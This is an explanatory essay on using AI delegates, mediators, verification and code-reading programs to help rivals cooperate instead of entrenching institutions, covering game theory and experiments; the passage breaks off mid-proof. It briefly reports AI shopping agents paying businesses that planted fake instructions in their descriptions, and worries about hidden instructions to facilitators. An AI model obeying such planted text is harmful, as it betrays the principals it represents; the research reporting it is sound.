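# AI-enabled coordination and verification as alternatives to institutional lock-in

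## Why might cheap cooperation replace entrenched institutions?

AI-enabled coordination is the use of advanced AI systems to help rivals reach agreements, commit to them and check that others comply. The rivals may be companies, states or, in time, AI systems themselves. Interest in the idea comes from a worry that, over the long run, competition can erode things people value even when every competitor would rather keep them. One response is entrenchment, which means deliberately making an institution or rule very hard to change so that its protection outlasts the pressure against it. Cheap cooperation, in which agreements are easy to make and reliably kept, could instead let competitors restrain one another where needed and revise the terms later, without freezing today's institutions in place.

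The argument for entrenchment has four steps. Competition rewards those who sacrifice other values for an advantage. Restraint lasts only if something enforces it. AI may soon make enforcement extremely durable. So people who want to protect something should build permanent institutions to do so now, before competition removes the chance or someone else makes worse ones permanent. The steps come from different writers, several of whom do not draw the final conclusion.

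### What competition wears away

Competitive value erosion is the gradual loss of things people care about because those who give them up outcompete those who do not. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits the phrase "value erosion" to the political scientist Allan Dafoe and uses the spread of farming as a historical example. Farming produced more food than foraging on the same land, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win territorial fights with foragers, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Over thousands of years foragers moved away, died or took up farming, without anyone choosing that outcome for humanity.

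*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) extends this process to an imagined future in which people exist as software copies of human minds and can duplicate themselves. To stay competitive, some of them hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, first arithmetic, then language, and eventually the management of their own lives. Others prefer to think for themselves, much as some people prefer to grow their own vegetables, and their share of the world's wealth shrinks. The process could end in a society of great wealth and technical skill in which nobody is conscious. In a milder version, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because play, friendship and art no longer bring an economic advantage. Bostrom predicts neither future but argues that nobody has good grounds for ruling them out, and that a population of software minds, which might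 double in days, could reach either one far faster than farmers displaced foragers.

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), a widely read blog essay, describes the general pattern and calls it a multipolar trap. When several parties compete for one thing, one of them notices that sacrificing some other value would give it an edge. Once it does so, the rest must follow or lose their place, and when all have followed they are as evenly matched as before but have lost that value. Examples that a reader collected in *Notes From Moloch* include arms races, educational credentials and the tactics politicians use to win elections. Alexander says the restraints on this process include spare resources, physical limits and coordination among the competitors, and expects technology to weaken them. Supporters of cheap cooperation disagree with Alexander about coordination, and much of the dispute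 is over whether AI will make it harder or easier.

### Why restraint seems to need enforcement

A single community does not escape the trap by protecting what it values. Suppose it taxes the most soulless forms of efficiency and subsidises a life with some leisure, a policy Bostrom prefers to an outright ban. Its citizens stop driving one another into drudgery, but the community now produces less than neighbours with no such tax, and the same selection starts again between communities. Bostrom concludes that this could be prevented only by a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top and therefore no outside competitor to punish it for its policies.

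Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, could be a world government, but he also counts a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. His remedy is therefore closer to a sufficiently strong web of agreements than it first appears.

Assadi sets out the options more loosely. A world government could stop competitive pressure from deciding the future. So could strong coordination among many independent actors, or a military technology that favoured defence so heavily that a community could simply ignore its competitors. If competition would decide the future in the absence of all three, the chance of that happening is at least

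P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

If we give each factor an even chance, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, before allowing for the possibility that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. These numbers only illustrate the formula. Cheap cooperation would lower the middle factor, and halving that factor would halve the product.

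People can coordinate without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, responded to overfishing by limiting the number of licences, dividing the waters into numbered spots, assigning the spots by lot, and having every boat move along one spot each day. They monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Assadi takes the case from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who documented many like it. The case is less encouraging for AI, because developers cannot see into one another's data centres the way the fishers could see one another's boats. International bodies also mostly lack the power to compel states. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that it thinks is building a bomb, but it cannot make the country stop.

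### Why AI might make enforcement durable

Past regimes have decayed because leaders died and their successors disagreed with them, officers mounted coups, or foreign armies invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these causes. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

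One argument that AGI could entrench institutions starts with how they preserve their aims. Readers of a written constitution cannot ask its drafters about a technology they never imagined, but an institution with AGI could store its aims as a complete mind and ask it. Error-correcting codes, which add redundant data so that damage can be detected and repaired, would keep the stored copy exact, and copies in many places would survive local disasters. The institution would also need loyal staff. AI systems would not age, and if they seemed to drift from their original values, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original and ask for its judgement. If the institution also had uncontested economic and military dominance, it could watch for rivals and suppress them easily.

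*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, compares consulting a fresh copy of an AI to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the US Supreme Court had a hard case. Two countries could in principle bind themselves by treaty in much the same way.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an institution is feasible, but say little about whether anyone will build one. They think it could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They are more confident about storing values than about preventing drift. The institution would also depend on solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve it.

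The three also give the definition of lock-in that much of this literature uses. An important feature of society's long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty beforehand about how it will turn out, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. A regime can be locked in even if its rulers could reform it, as long as they almost certainly never will. Lock-in can also be unintended. Human extinction would qualify, as would a scattering of independent settlers into space that made global coordination permanently infeasible. Entrenchment is therefore one way to reach lock-in, and unchecked competition may be another.

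The argument for entrenchment gets its urgency from the possibility that AI will let somebody make their rules permanent. If it does, people who hold back on principle leave the choice to people who do not. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman partly agree, suggesting that it might be good to enshrine some basic human rights and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from winning permanently. Bostrom is more cautious about timing. He writes that even if only a singleton could avert disaster, that would not settle which policies to promote today, since a singleton might also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

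### The trouble with fixing things now

The main worry about entrenchment is that it preserves the errors of whoever does the entrenching. Few people today would want to be permanently bound by the moral views of any past century, and nothing suggests that the present is an exception. According to Forethought's essay, new generations have helped to change moral views partly because their elders could not fully control what they came to believe. People who can design the minds that succeed them might stop that process, even if no dictator forced them to.

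The AI alignment researcher Christiano guesses, in the discussion beneath Christiano's essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, that humanity might lose about 10 per cent of the future's potential value through avoidable failures to think well about what it wants, and another 10 per cent through harder failures. Christiano thinks the main driver of the avoidable losses is the ability to lock in a poor view. The researcher Wei Dai guesses in reply that the total loss is far higher, "easily >50%". The two disagree about how often people recover from bad ideas by themselves. Wei Dai also suggests that good habits of reasoning may have spread largely because societies that lacked them lost out, which would complicate the case for reducing competition.

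Christiano proposes separating competition from deliberation. AI systems would earn money for people, keep them safe and even fight on their behalf, while people took their time deciding what to do with the resources. This would not require halting competition or setting permanent rules. But the separation would be imperfect, because talking to other people is part of thinking well and also an opportunity to manipulate them. Christiano is also inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI might make easy. That caution applies to easier cooperation as much as to entrenchment, since people could bind themselves to a mistake.

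### The rival proposal

The case for cheap cooperation rests on the view that competition does damage because deals fail. Two AI companies that skimp on safety testing to get ahead of each other would both prefer that neither did. An agreement can cover that one harmful practice, leave the rest of the competition alone, and lapse or change as the parties learn more. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools that could help, such as AI negotiators, AI arbitrators and confidential monitoring. Forethought thinks the benefits of better coordination "might be close to necessary" for a safe transition to powerful AI, because without it developers have reason to race. The term "defense-favoured" reflects a fear that the same tools could serve cartels and coup plotters.

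The diagnosis is right about some kinds of competition and wrong about others. Two ordinary powers in an arms race would both gain from smaller arsenals, so they have reason to make a deal. A power that valued weapons or growth for their own sake would gain nothing from one. Bostrom assumes that at least some people alive today would copy themselves without limit and happily give up leisure if they could. Everyone else can agree on how to deal with such competitors, but they would then have to enforce the agreement on outsiders who never wanted it. A competitor willing to lie or exploit others also has options that a decent one lacks. Cheap cooperation therefore addresses the part of the problem in which everybody loses from the race, and the size of that part depends on what future competitors turn out to want.

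### Why rivals fail to reach deals

The standard model of a race that everybody loses is the prisoner's dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to keep or skip a costly safety test. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

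| | B keeps the test | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the test** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A skips the test** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the test, A gets 5 by skipping and 3 by keeping. If B skips, A gets 1 by skipping and 0 by keeping. Skipping is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both skip and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept the test. This is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

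An enforceable contract changes each company's best choice. Suppose the companies agree that anyone who skips the test pays a fine of more than 2. Skipping then brings less than 3 against a rival who keeps the test and less than 0 against one who skips, so keeping the test is better in both cases. The fine works only if somebody notices the breach. With a fine of 4 and a 50% chance of detection, the expected penalty is exactly 2, and the contract would fail if detection were any less likely.

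*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, bases its way out on the assumption that people are 95 per cent selfish instead of wholly selfish. That is not enough goodwill to sustain cooperation in this game, at least if it means that a player gives its own payoff a weight of 0.95 and the rival's a weight of 0.05. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3, while defecting against one is worth 4.75. Mild goodwill can be enough in games where the temptation to defect is smaller.

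The game shows what happens when players cannot make a contract, but not why they cannot. The political scientist James Fearon asked that question about war in 1995, and Assadi builds on his answer. Because war destroys lives and property, there should be some division of the stakes that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational states fight anyway mainly because of private information and the inability to commit. The cost of bargaining is a third obstacle, and one numerical example can show all three.

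Two sides, A and B, can share or fight over a prize worth 100 a year for ten years, or 1,000 in total. A fight costs each side 20, and the winner takes all that remains of the prize. Neither side discounts the future, and both are risk-neutral. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting at the start is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 20 = 480 to each, while a binding even split is worth 500. Both sides prefer any binding division that gives each more than 480 to fighting, so A's share can be anywhere between 480 and 520. The width of that range, 40, is the combined cost of fighting.

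Private information can prevent a peaceful bargain. Suppose two sides are contesting a prize worth 1,000, fighting would cost each of them 20, and each privately believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Each then values the fight at 580, so no division of the prize satisfies both. At these costs, bargaining breaks down whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 104 per cent, so slight overconfidence on both sides is enough. Sharing information would help, but it is often dangerous. Assadi's example is that the United States might find it hard to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without revealing something that helped an enemy destroy them. Resolve is even harder to prove, because people have no reliable lie detector. Each side also has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, and better negotiators could reduce that incentive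 but not eliminate it.

**The cost of bargaining.** The even split saves each side 20 compared with fighting. If the talks cost each side more than 20 in time, staff and delay, the deal isn't worth making, even though both know it exists. Two parties can usually reach a deal, but two hundred parties form 19,900 pairs, any of which might quarrel. Assadi connects this to the economist Ronald Coase's argument that rational parties would always find an efficient bargain if bargaining cost nothing, so when they clearly haven't found one, it makes sense to look for what is in the way.

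**The inability to commit.** Suppose neither of those obstacles exists, so both sides know the odds exactly and can negotiate freely. B has an even chance of winning today, but both know its chance will fall to 10 per cent from year two, perhaps because A's economy or technology is about to surge.

In year two, 900 of the prize is left. A can expect 0.9 × 900 − 20 = 790 from fighting for it, so A will accept no less than that, which leaves at most 110 for B. In year one, A can give B at most the whole year's 100. B can therefore expect at most 100 + 110 = 210 from peace, against 480 from fighting at once, so B fights.

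Both sides are worse off as a result. In year one, A would sincerely promise an even split. But in year two, A would stand to get 450 over the remaining nine years by keeping the promise and 790 by breaking it. B can work this out in advance. Good information doesn't solve the problem, because B is right to fear that A will break the promise.

Whether peace is possible depends on the size of the shift. If q is B's chance of winning from year two, the most that peace can offer B is 120 + 900q, which reaches 480 when q is 0.4. Peace is therefore possible if B's chance falls from 50 to 40 per cent, because A can compensate B in the first year, but not if it falls further. Shifts on that scale have happened. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and considers whether a similar acceleration might one day put a single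 country far ahead of the rest.

A credible commitment, a promise others can rely on because the promiser cannot break it or would not gain by doing so, would preserve the peace. If A deposited more than 340 with someone both sides trusted, and lost the deposit by attacking, then attacking in year two would bring A less than the 450 it gets from keeping its word. Assadi describes a proposal of this kind by Jon Hovi and colleagues, under which countries that sign a climate treaty would place large sums in escrow. The problem then becomes finding a holder for the money whom A cannot bribe or conquer.

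### Which obstacle each tool is meant to remove

Several kinds of AI tool take aim at these obstacles, and they do different jobs.

| Tool | Obstacle | How it is meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| AI delegates, which negotiate for a person or organisation, and neutral AI mediators | Cost of bargaining | They explore many possible deals at once and return to their principals only for the important choices |
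| AI arbitrators | Cost of bargaining | Cheap, quick rulings make it worth signing deals that a long dispute would ruin |
| Programs that read each other's code | Inability to commit | Each side can see, before acting, that the other's program will cooperate if its own does |
| Commitment devices, such as escrow or jointly built enforcement systems | Inability to commit | They make a broken promise costly or impossible |
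| Verification of AI development | Private information about who is keeping the deal | Rivals gain justified confidence that nobody is secretly breaking the agreement |
| AI inspectors | Private information too sensitive to share | An AI system examines the secrets and reports only the answers to agreed questions |

Some tools serve more than one purpose. Verification helps with commitment as well as information, since a penalty deters nobody if breaches stay hidden, and an AI mediator that can keep secrets may narrow the gap between two sides' estimates of their strength. But a tool helps only if it addresses the obstacle at hand. In the ten-year example, neither a faster negotiator nor a perfect inspector of A's present arsenal would help B, because B already knows the odds. B needs a reason to trust what A says it will do in year two.

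## Can AI delegates make agreements cheaper to reach?

Of the obstacles to agreement, AI looks most likely to reduce the burden of bargaining, because most of that burden is the time people spend reading, talking, drafting and waiting. How much this would help depends on how many deals fail for lack of time rather than for reasons that faster negotiation can't fix.

### Coase's claim

Coase argued that if bargaining costs nothing, a polluter and its neighbour will reach an efficient deal without a regulator. Suppose a factory's smoke does $60 of damage to the laundry next door, and a filter would cost $40. If the law gives the laundry a right to clean air, the factory buys the filter because that is cheaper than paying for the damage. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry pays it between $40 and $60 to fit the filter. The factory fits the filter in both cases, and the law affects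 only who pays. But in the second case, the deal leaves the two of them only $20 better off in total, so if lawyers and meetings cost more than that, they won't make the deal and the pollution will continue.

Most harms spread over many more people, each of whom loses too little to hire a lawyer. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposes giving everyone an AI delegate that represents its owner's preferences well enough to make thousands of tiny bargains. (Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) In one example, the delegate of a parent whose child has asthma sets a high price for driving a diesel truck down their street. The truck's delegate either pays this "clean air fee" or picks another route. When a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the delegates drop the price to zero, whereas a flat ban on traffic would treat the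 two journeys alike.

Krier admits that somebody must first decide who holds which right, and that the choice affects more than who pays. A poor farmer who needs cash now might sell the right to clean air cheaply. People also tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it.

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more guarded in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They agree that AI could learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost. But they also point out that human bargaining ends partly because people run out of time, whereas a delegate could start negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 while conducting many other negotiations. Delegates might also ask questions that people are afraid to ask. A job applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave because of what the employer might infer, but if both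 sides commit their delegates in advance to asking every lawful question, the employer can't infer anything from the question.

The drawback is that people make more requests when asking takes less effort. Employers already receive so many AI-written applications that the right candidate is harder to find. Sellers may also respond to shopping agents by making prices more confusing. Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

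### Facilitation, negotiation and arbitration

Forethought's sketches of coordination technology turn this general idea into particular products, arranged roughly by how achievable Forethought thinks they are with present AI.

An AI facilitator could privately interview between 3 and 300 people, each at a convenient time, and map where they agree and disagree. It would then identify whose knowledge might make a difference, propose a next step, and revise the proposal as people approve or object. Forethought considers this fairly feasible already. Its main worries are that participants might lie or hide instructions to the AI in their answers, and that the process might work no better than a meeting.

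In a negotiation, each side's delegate reads the background documents and asks its principal what matters most. A neutral AI mediator hears both sides' secrets, keeps them confidential, and searches for a deal that both would like. Forethought is less confident here because high-stakes talks need a level of security that does not exist yet, and nobody knows how to make a delegate reliably serve its principal's deeper interests instead of pleasing them in the moment. Delegation is also harder for some tasks than others. Shahidi and colleagues observe that a house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer cares about dozens of things and may struggle to list them.

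Arbitration is meant to remove the fear of a ruinous dispute. The AI arbitrator first checks its interpretation of the contract with both parties. If they later have a dispute, it gathers records, interviews them, considers how the case would be judged from different viewpoints, and explains its ruling. Money held in escrow can then move automatically. A party who objects can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, then a larger one for a human review, and finally go to court.

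Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps, but not well enough when the stakes are high. They handle conflicting evidence about physical events badly, and no one can yet prove that an AI judge is neutral. Courts would also have to uphold the rulings. Forethought therefore suggests starting with small disputes in purely digital settings, where the evidence is easier to trust.

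### What happened when people tried it

The strongest evidence is for facilitation. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Members of a small group, typically five, each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many candidate group statements. A second predicts how each member would rank them, and a ranked-choice count of those predicted votes picks the winner. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay about the system, calls this a simulated election. Members then criticise the winning statement in private, and the system drafts again.

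In the main comparison, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the human mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for statements the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. In three further sets of groups, people chose the revised statement over the first draft 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Groups were also less divided after mediated deliberation, but not after members simply read one another's opinions.

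These are good results for a system based on a language model that was already dated in 2024. However, the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Participants only had to endorse a paragraph, without giving up money, territory or a lead over a competitor, so the study is much stronger evidence for AI facilitation than for AI negotiation. Once it had the critiques, the machine also tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight, which some groups would welcome and others would not.

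Results were more mixed when people bargained with money at stake. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, each knowing only their own valuations. Everyone played one game with an AI advisor that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that could take the turn itself. Players could always ignore the AI. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had captured about 54 per cent of the greatest possible gains. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, while the advisor and the coach added almost nothing.

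Yet 44 per cent of the players said they would choose the advisor next time, and only 19 per cent the delegate. Zhu and colleagues think people edited the AI's good proposals back towards cautious, even-looking swaps. The delegate's users did not seem to take advantage of the other players. Trades that people proposed without help created more joint value in delegate games (3.11 units) than in advisor games (2.68 units).

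The delegate's gain is only suggestive, because it is no longer statistically significant after correction for testing three kinds of assistant (p = 0.10). Part of the gain is probably luck, because groups with the delegate reached about 62 per cent of the maximum, slightly more than the 60 per cent that the same AI reached in simulations where it played every seat, even though a third of the players never let the delegate make an offer.

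In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft simulated a market with no human participants, in which AI agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 restaurants or building contractors. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, the best models came close to the highest possible consumer welfare. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut welfare by 4 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 with its reasoning set to minimal, and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

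Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw, which casts doubt on the hope that delegates will weigh thousands of options. They accepted the first proposal 60 to 100 per cent of the time, giving the fastest business an advantage of 10 to 30 times over the slower ones. Some models also paid businesses that had planted fake instructions in their descriptions. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may be out of date. Within that set, however, greater capability did not stop models from accepting offers too quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every trick the researchers tried, but in some conditions it still took the first offer every time.

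Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents in a market for real goods. In December 2025, the company's AI model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with a budget of $100 each then haggled on the office messaging system without checking back with the employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People rated the deals as fair on average, though one agent bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to one they already had.

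Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, instead of Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus users also closed about two more deals each. Instructions to haggle aggressively made no measurable difference.

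The people with the weaker agent did not notice. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else did, and of the 28 who had each model once across the two mixed markets, 11 preferred the results from Haiku. This was a friendly market among self-selected colleagues, and the gap could be wider among strangers with more to lose. Krier expects the problem to fade as delegates become cheap, noting that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and suggests public vouchers for basic delegates in the meantime. But Shahidi and colleagues raise the possibility that delegates will perform better with more computing power, in which case the side with more at stake, or more money, would buy more of it. A government that suspected its rival had the better delegate would then have good reason not to negotiate.

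### The deals that secrecy blocks

Even if every delegate were equally good, instant and free, some worthwhile deals would still fail, as the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983.

Suppose a seller values an item at c and a buyer values it at v. Each value is independently and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each person knows only their own. They should trade whenever v is greater than c, for a gain of v − c. If they always do, the average gain is 1/6, counting the cases where they shouldn't trade as zero.

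The buyer and seller cannot capture all the gains from trade because each benefits from misstating their value. Suppose both name a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade halfway between. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who meets an honest seller expects to gain 0.16 by naming 0.8. By naming 0.53, the buyer loses some trades but pays less in the rest, and expects to gain 0.21. The seller has the same incentive to name a price above cost. When each side names its best price given the other's strategy, the standard solution has them trading only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4. A buyer at 0.6 and a seller at 0.4 therefore don't trade, even though a deal would have made them 0.2 better off in total.

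The gap v − c takes a positive value d with density 1 − d, so the gains that survive are

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which equals 9/64.

That is about 84 per cent of the 1/6 that trade could yield on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure does better on average if each side joins voluntarily, already knowing its own value, and no outside money is added. This holds even if both sides tell their values to a perfectly discreet AI mediator. An outsider could remove any gain from lying by charging the buyer the seller's value and paying the seller the buyer's value, but the subsidy would average 1/6, as much as all the gains from trade.

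Forethought concedes that parties will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator, and hopes to make opportunities to do so rare or hard to spot. Using a loyal delegate doesn't solve this, because a loyal delegate would misstate the price its principal is willing to accept when that helped the principal.

There are ways round the limit, and AI might help with some of them. If a trusted system could check a party's records and confirm how much the deal is worth to it without disclosing anything else, that party would have less to lie about. If two companies agree today on how to settle next year's disputes, before either knows what will be at stake, they can in principle capture all the gains. A crowded market for ordinary goods also weakens the temptation to bid too low, because a buyer who does so loses the item to someone else. Even capturing 84 per cent of the gains would be a large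 improvement on the many bargains that capture nothing today because nobody starts them.

### When thousands must agree

Larger groups face another problem, which depends on who holds the right. A developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street may be blocked by one who holds out for a fortune. If a factory has the right to pollute and the residents must pay it to stop, some may free-ride and let their neighbours pay.

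Krier proposes a bargaining club to deal with hold-outs. Each homeowner privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with a common price for all. Krier argues that owners then do best to be honest, since inflating their figure only risks losing the deal. That is right if no owner's figure can affect the price. Even then, the deal can fail. Suppose each owner's minimum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the developer can afford 75 apiece. The average minimum is only 50, so there is plenty to share, but the chance that all of ten owners would accept 75 is 0.75 to the tenth power, about 6 per cent. For a hundred owners it is close to zero. If the club instead paid each owner the figure they entered, everyone would inflate it.

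Krier adds a tax on the value that people claim and a requirement that anyone who vetoes a project compensate the people who lose by the veto. Either rule might work, but both make refusal costly, so they need an authority that can impose them on people who never agreed to them.

Now suppose the factory has the right to pollute. Clean air would be worth 10 to each of 10,000 residents, and the factory will fit a filter for 50,000, half their total gain. Krier imagines delegates forming a coalition of 10,000 residents "in a nanosecond". Delegates could find one another that fast, but each resident still does best if the others pay, and a delegate that serves one resident faithfully will notice this. Forethought worries that automated coordination may weaken the social pressures that now make people more public-spirited, which would make free-riding worse.

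An assurance contract partly solves this problem. Each resident who signs pledges 8, and the pledges bind only if 6,250 people sign, which raises exactly 50,000. Nobody risks paying for a filter that never arrives. But a resident gains 2 by signing only if exactly 6,249 others have signed. If the others have already reached the target, signing costs the resident 8 and changes nothing. Signing is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the resident's signature is decisive is more than four times the chance that the others will reach the target without it. That is rarely true among thousands of people whose choices are uncertain. Nobody signing is also a stable outcome, because one pledge alone achieves nothing.

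The economist Alexander Tabarrok's variant, the dominant assurance contract, removes that last difficulty. The organiser promises everyone who signs a small bonus if the drive fails, so people gain by signing even when the drive looks hopeless. They are still tempted to hold back when success looks certain. Requiring all 10,000 to sign at 5 each would make every signature decisive, but one resident who doesn't care about smoke could block the plan.

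Delegates could run such drives constantly and cheaply, and adjust the terms after each failure. That should make possible some local projects that no volunteer has time to organise. A small group of AI developers or governments is better placed than a town to reach an agreement, because each member knows that its refusal could plausibly wreck the deal. Free-riding is a smaller worry in such a group, at least until a newcomer that never signed catches up.

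### What free bargaining would leave undone

Inexpensive AI delegates would mostly help complete deals that both sides already want but that fail because of paperwork, delay or fear of a long dispute. There may be many such deals. Delegates would capture only part of the gains where the parties hide what a deal is worth to them, and little where thousands of parties must all consent or all contribute.

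Krier concedes that better delegates would not solve two problems. Someone planning to release a pathogen is not looking to bargain, so the state must prohibit and prevent some acts outright, as well as enforce the contracts that delegates sign. And people who hold political power cannot credibly promise to refrain from using it, since no higher court can hold them to it. Krier hopes that public records of every deal and automated audits would increase the consequences of betrayal. That may deter a corrupt planning office, but it would do much less to restrain a state that expects to become strong enough to ignore its critics.

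## Can programs that read each other's code cooperate?

Better negotiations do little to reassure a party that fears its rival will break a promise, because they don't change what the rival will want to do later. Software might help. If two companies each hand a decision to a program and let the other read its code, each can see what the other's program will do, and under what conditions, before relying on it.

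In an open-source game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program reads the other programs and then outputs a move for its player. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one while the others keep theirs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defined the idea using the example of two programmers who share a computer. Each decides whether to open some private disk space to the public. Both gain if both open it, but each does best when only the other does, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

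### Cooperating with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's solution uses the fact, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions to run and a piece of text to read. Each player submits this program:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

In the safety-test game, with its payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, keeping the test counts as cooperating and skipping it counts as defecting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses the same payoffs to study programs written by language models. If both companies submit the copy-matching program, the texts match and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, A's program defects, and B gets at most 1. Neither company gains by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though the companies play only once, with no court and no reputation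 at stake.

Cooperation fails in the ordinary game because A's move cannot depend on B's. In the open-source game, A's program can read B's, so a change to B's program can change A's move.

Later writers named this program CliqueBot. It cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so if one version has an extra comment, or one is written in Python and the other in C++, the two defect against each other. The players could add a list of approved programs, but then people would have to judge each program in advance. The problem is smaller for two companies that are already negotiating, because they can agree on one text, but it is serious when strangers' programs meet or when one side fixes a bug without telling the other.

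### Cooperating on proof

A program that could work out what its opponent will do wouldn't need an exact match. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Their FairBot could search for ever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, analysed a version with a limit on its search, DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Others now call it DupocBot. Its rule is:

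*Search for a proof, at most k characters long, that the opponent will cooperate with this program. If the search finds one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The proofs are written in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can express facts about what any computer program does. The simplest search goes through every string of characters up to the limit and checks whether it is a valid proof that the other program cooperates. CooperateBot cooperates whatever it reads, and there is a short proof of this, so DupocBot cooperates with it. DefectBot always defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and DupocBot defects.

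The limit k has to be large, because even obvious facts take space to prove. Critch and colleagues note that ten characters are too few to prove that DefectBot defects, but that a billion, or about 200,000 pages, should be enough.

DupocBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. As long as the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. A programmer can hide a defection in tangled code, but that only makes a proof harder to find, and DupocBot defects when it finds no proof.

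An opponent facing DupocBot can therefore get 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, or 0 if it cooperates but DupocBot fails to prove that it will, but it can never get 5. If two DupocBots cooperate with each other, neither player can do better by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

### What happens when DupocBot meets itself

It is harder to see whether two DupocBots do cooperate. Each will cooperate only after finding a proof that the other will. Proving this seems to require proving that the other finds a proof that the first one finds a proof, and so on without end. If so, no finite proof could contain every step, both searches would run out, and both programs would defect. When Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 per cent predicted defection.

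They were wrong, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "the statement P has a proof", and put ⊢ in front of anything that the system can prove. Löb's theorem is:

If ⊢ (□P → P), then ⊢ P.

In words, if the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. This condition is harder to meet than it looks. For example, let P be "0 = 1". If the system could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent system cannot prove that conditional statement. The condition holds for DupocBot only because finding a proof of cooperation makes the program cooperate.

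Let P be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot". In the following argument, we ignore the limit on proof length for now.

1. If P has a proof, DupocBot's search finds it and DupocBot cooperates, which makes P true. This follows from the program's text, so the system can prove □P → P.
2. Logicians have a standard method for building sentences that refer to themselves. Use it to build a sentence Ψ that means "if Ψ has a proof, then P". In symbols, Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → P).
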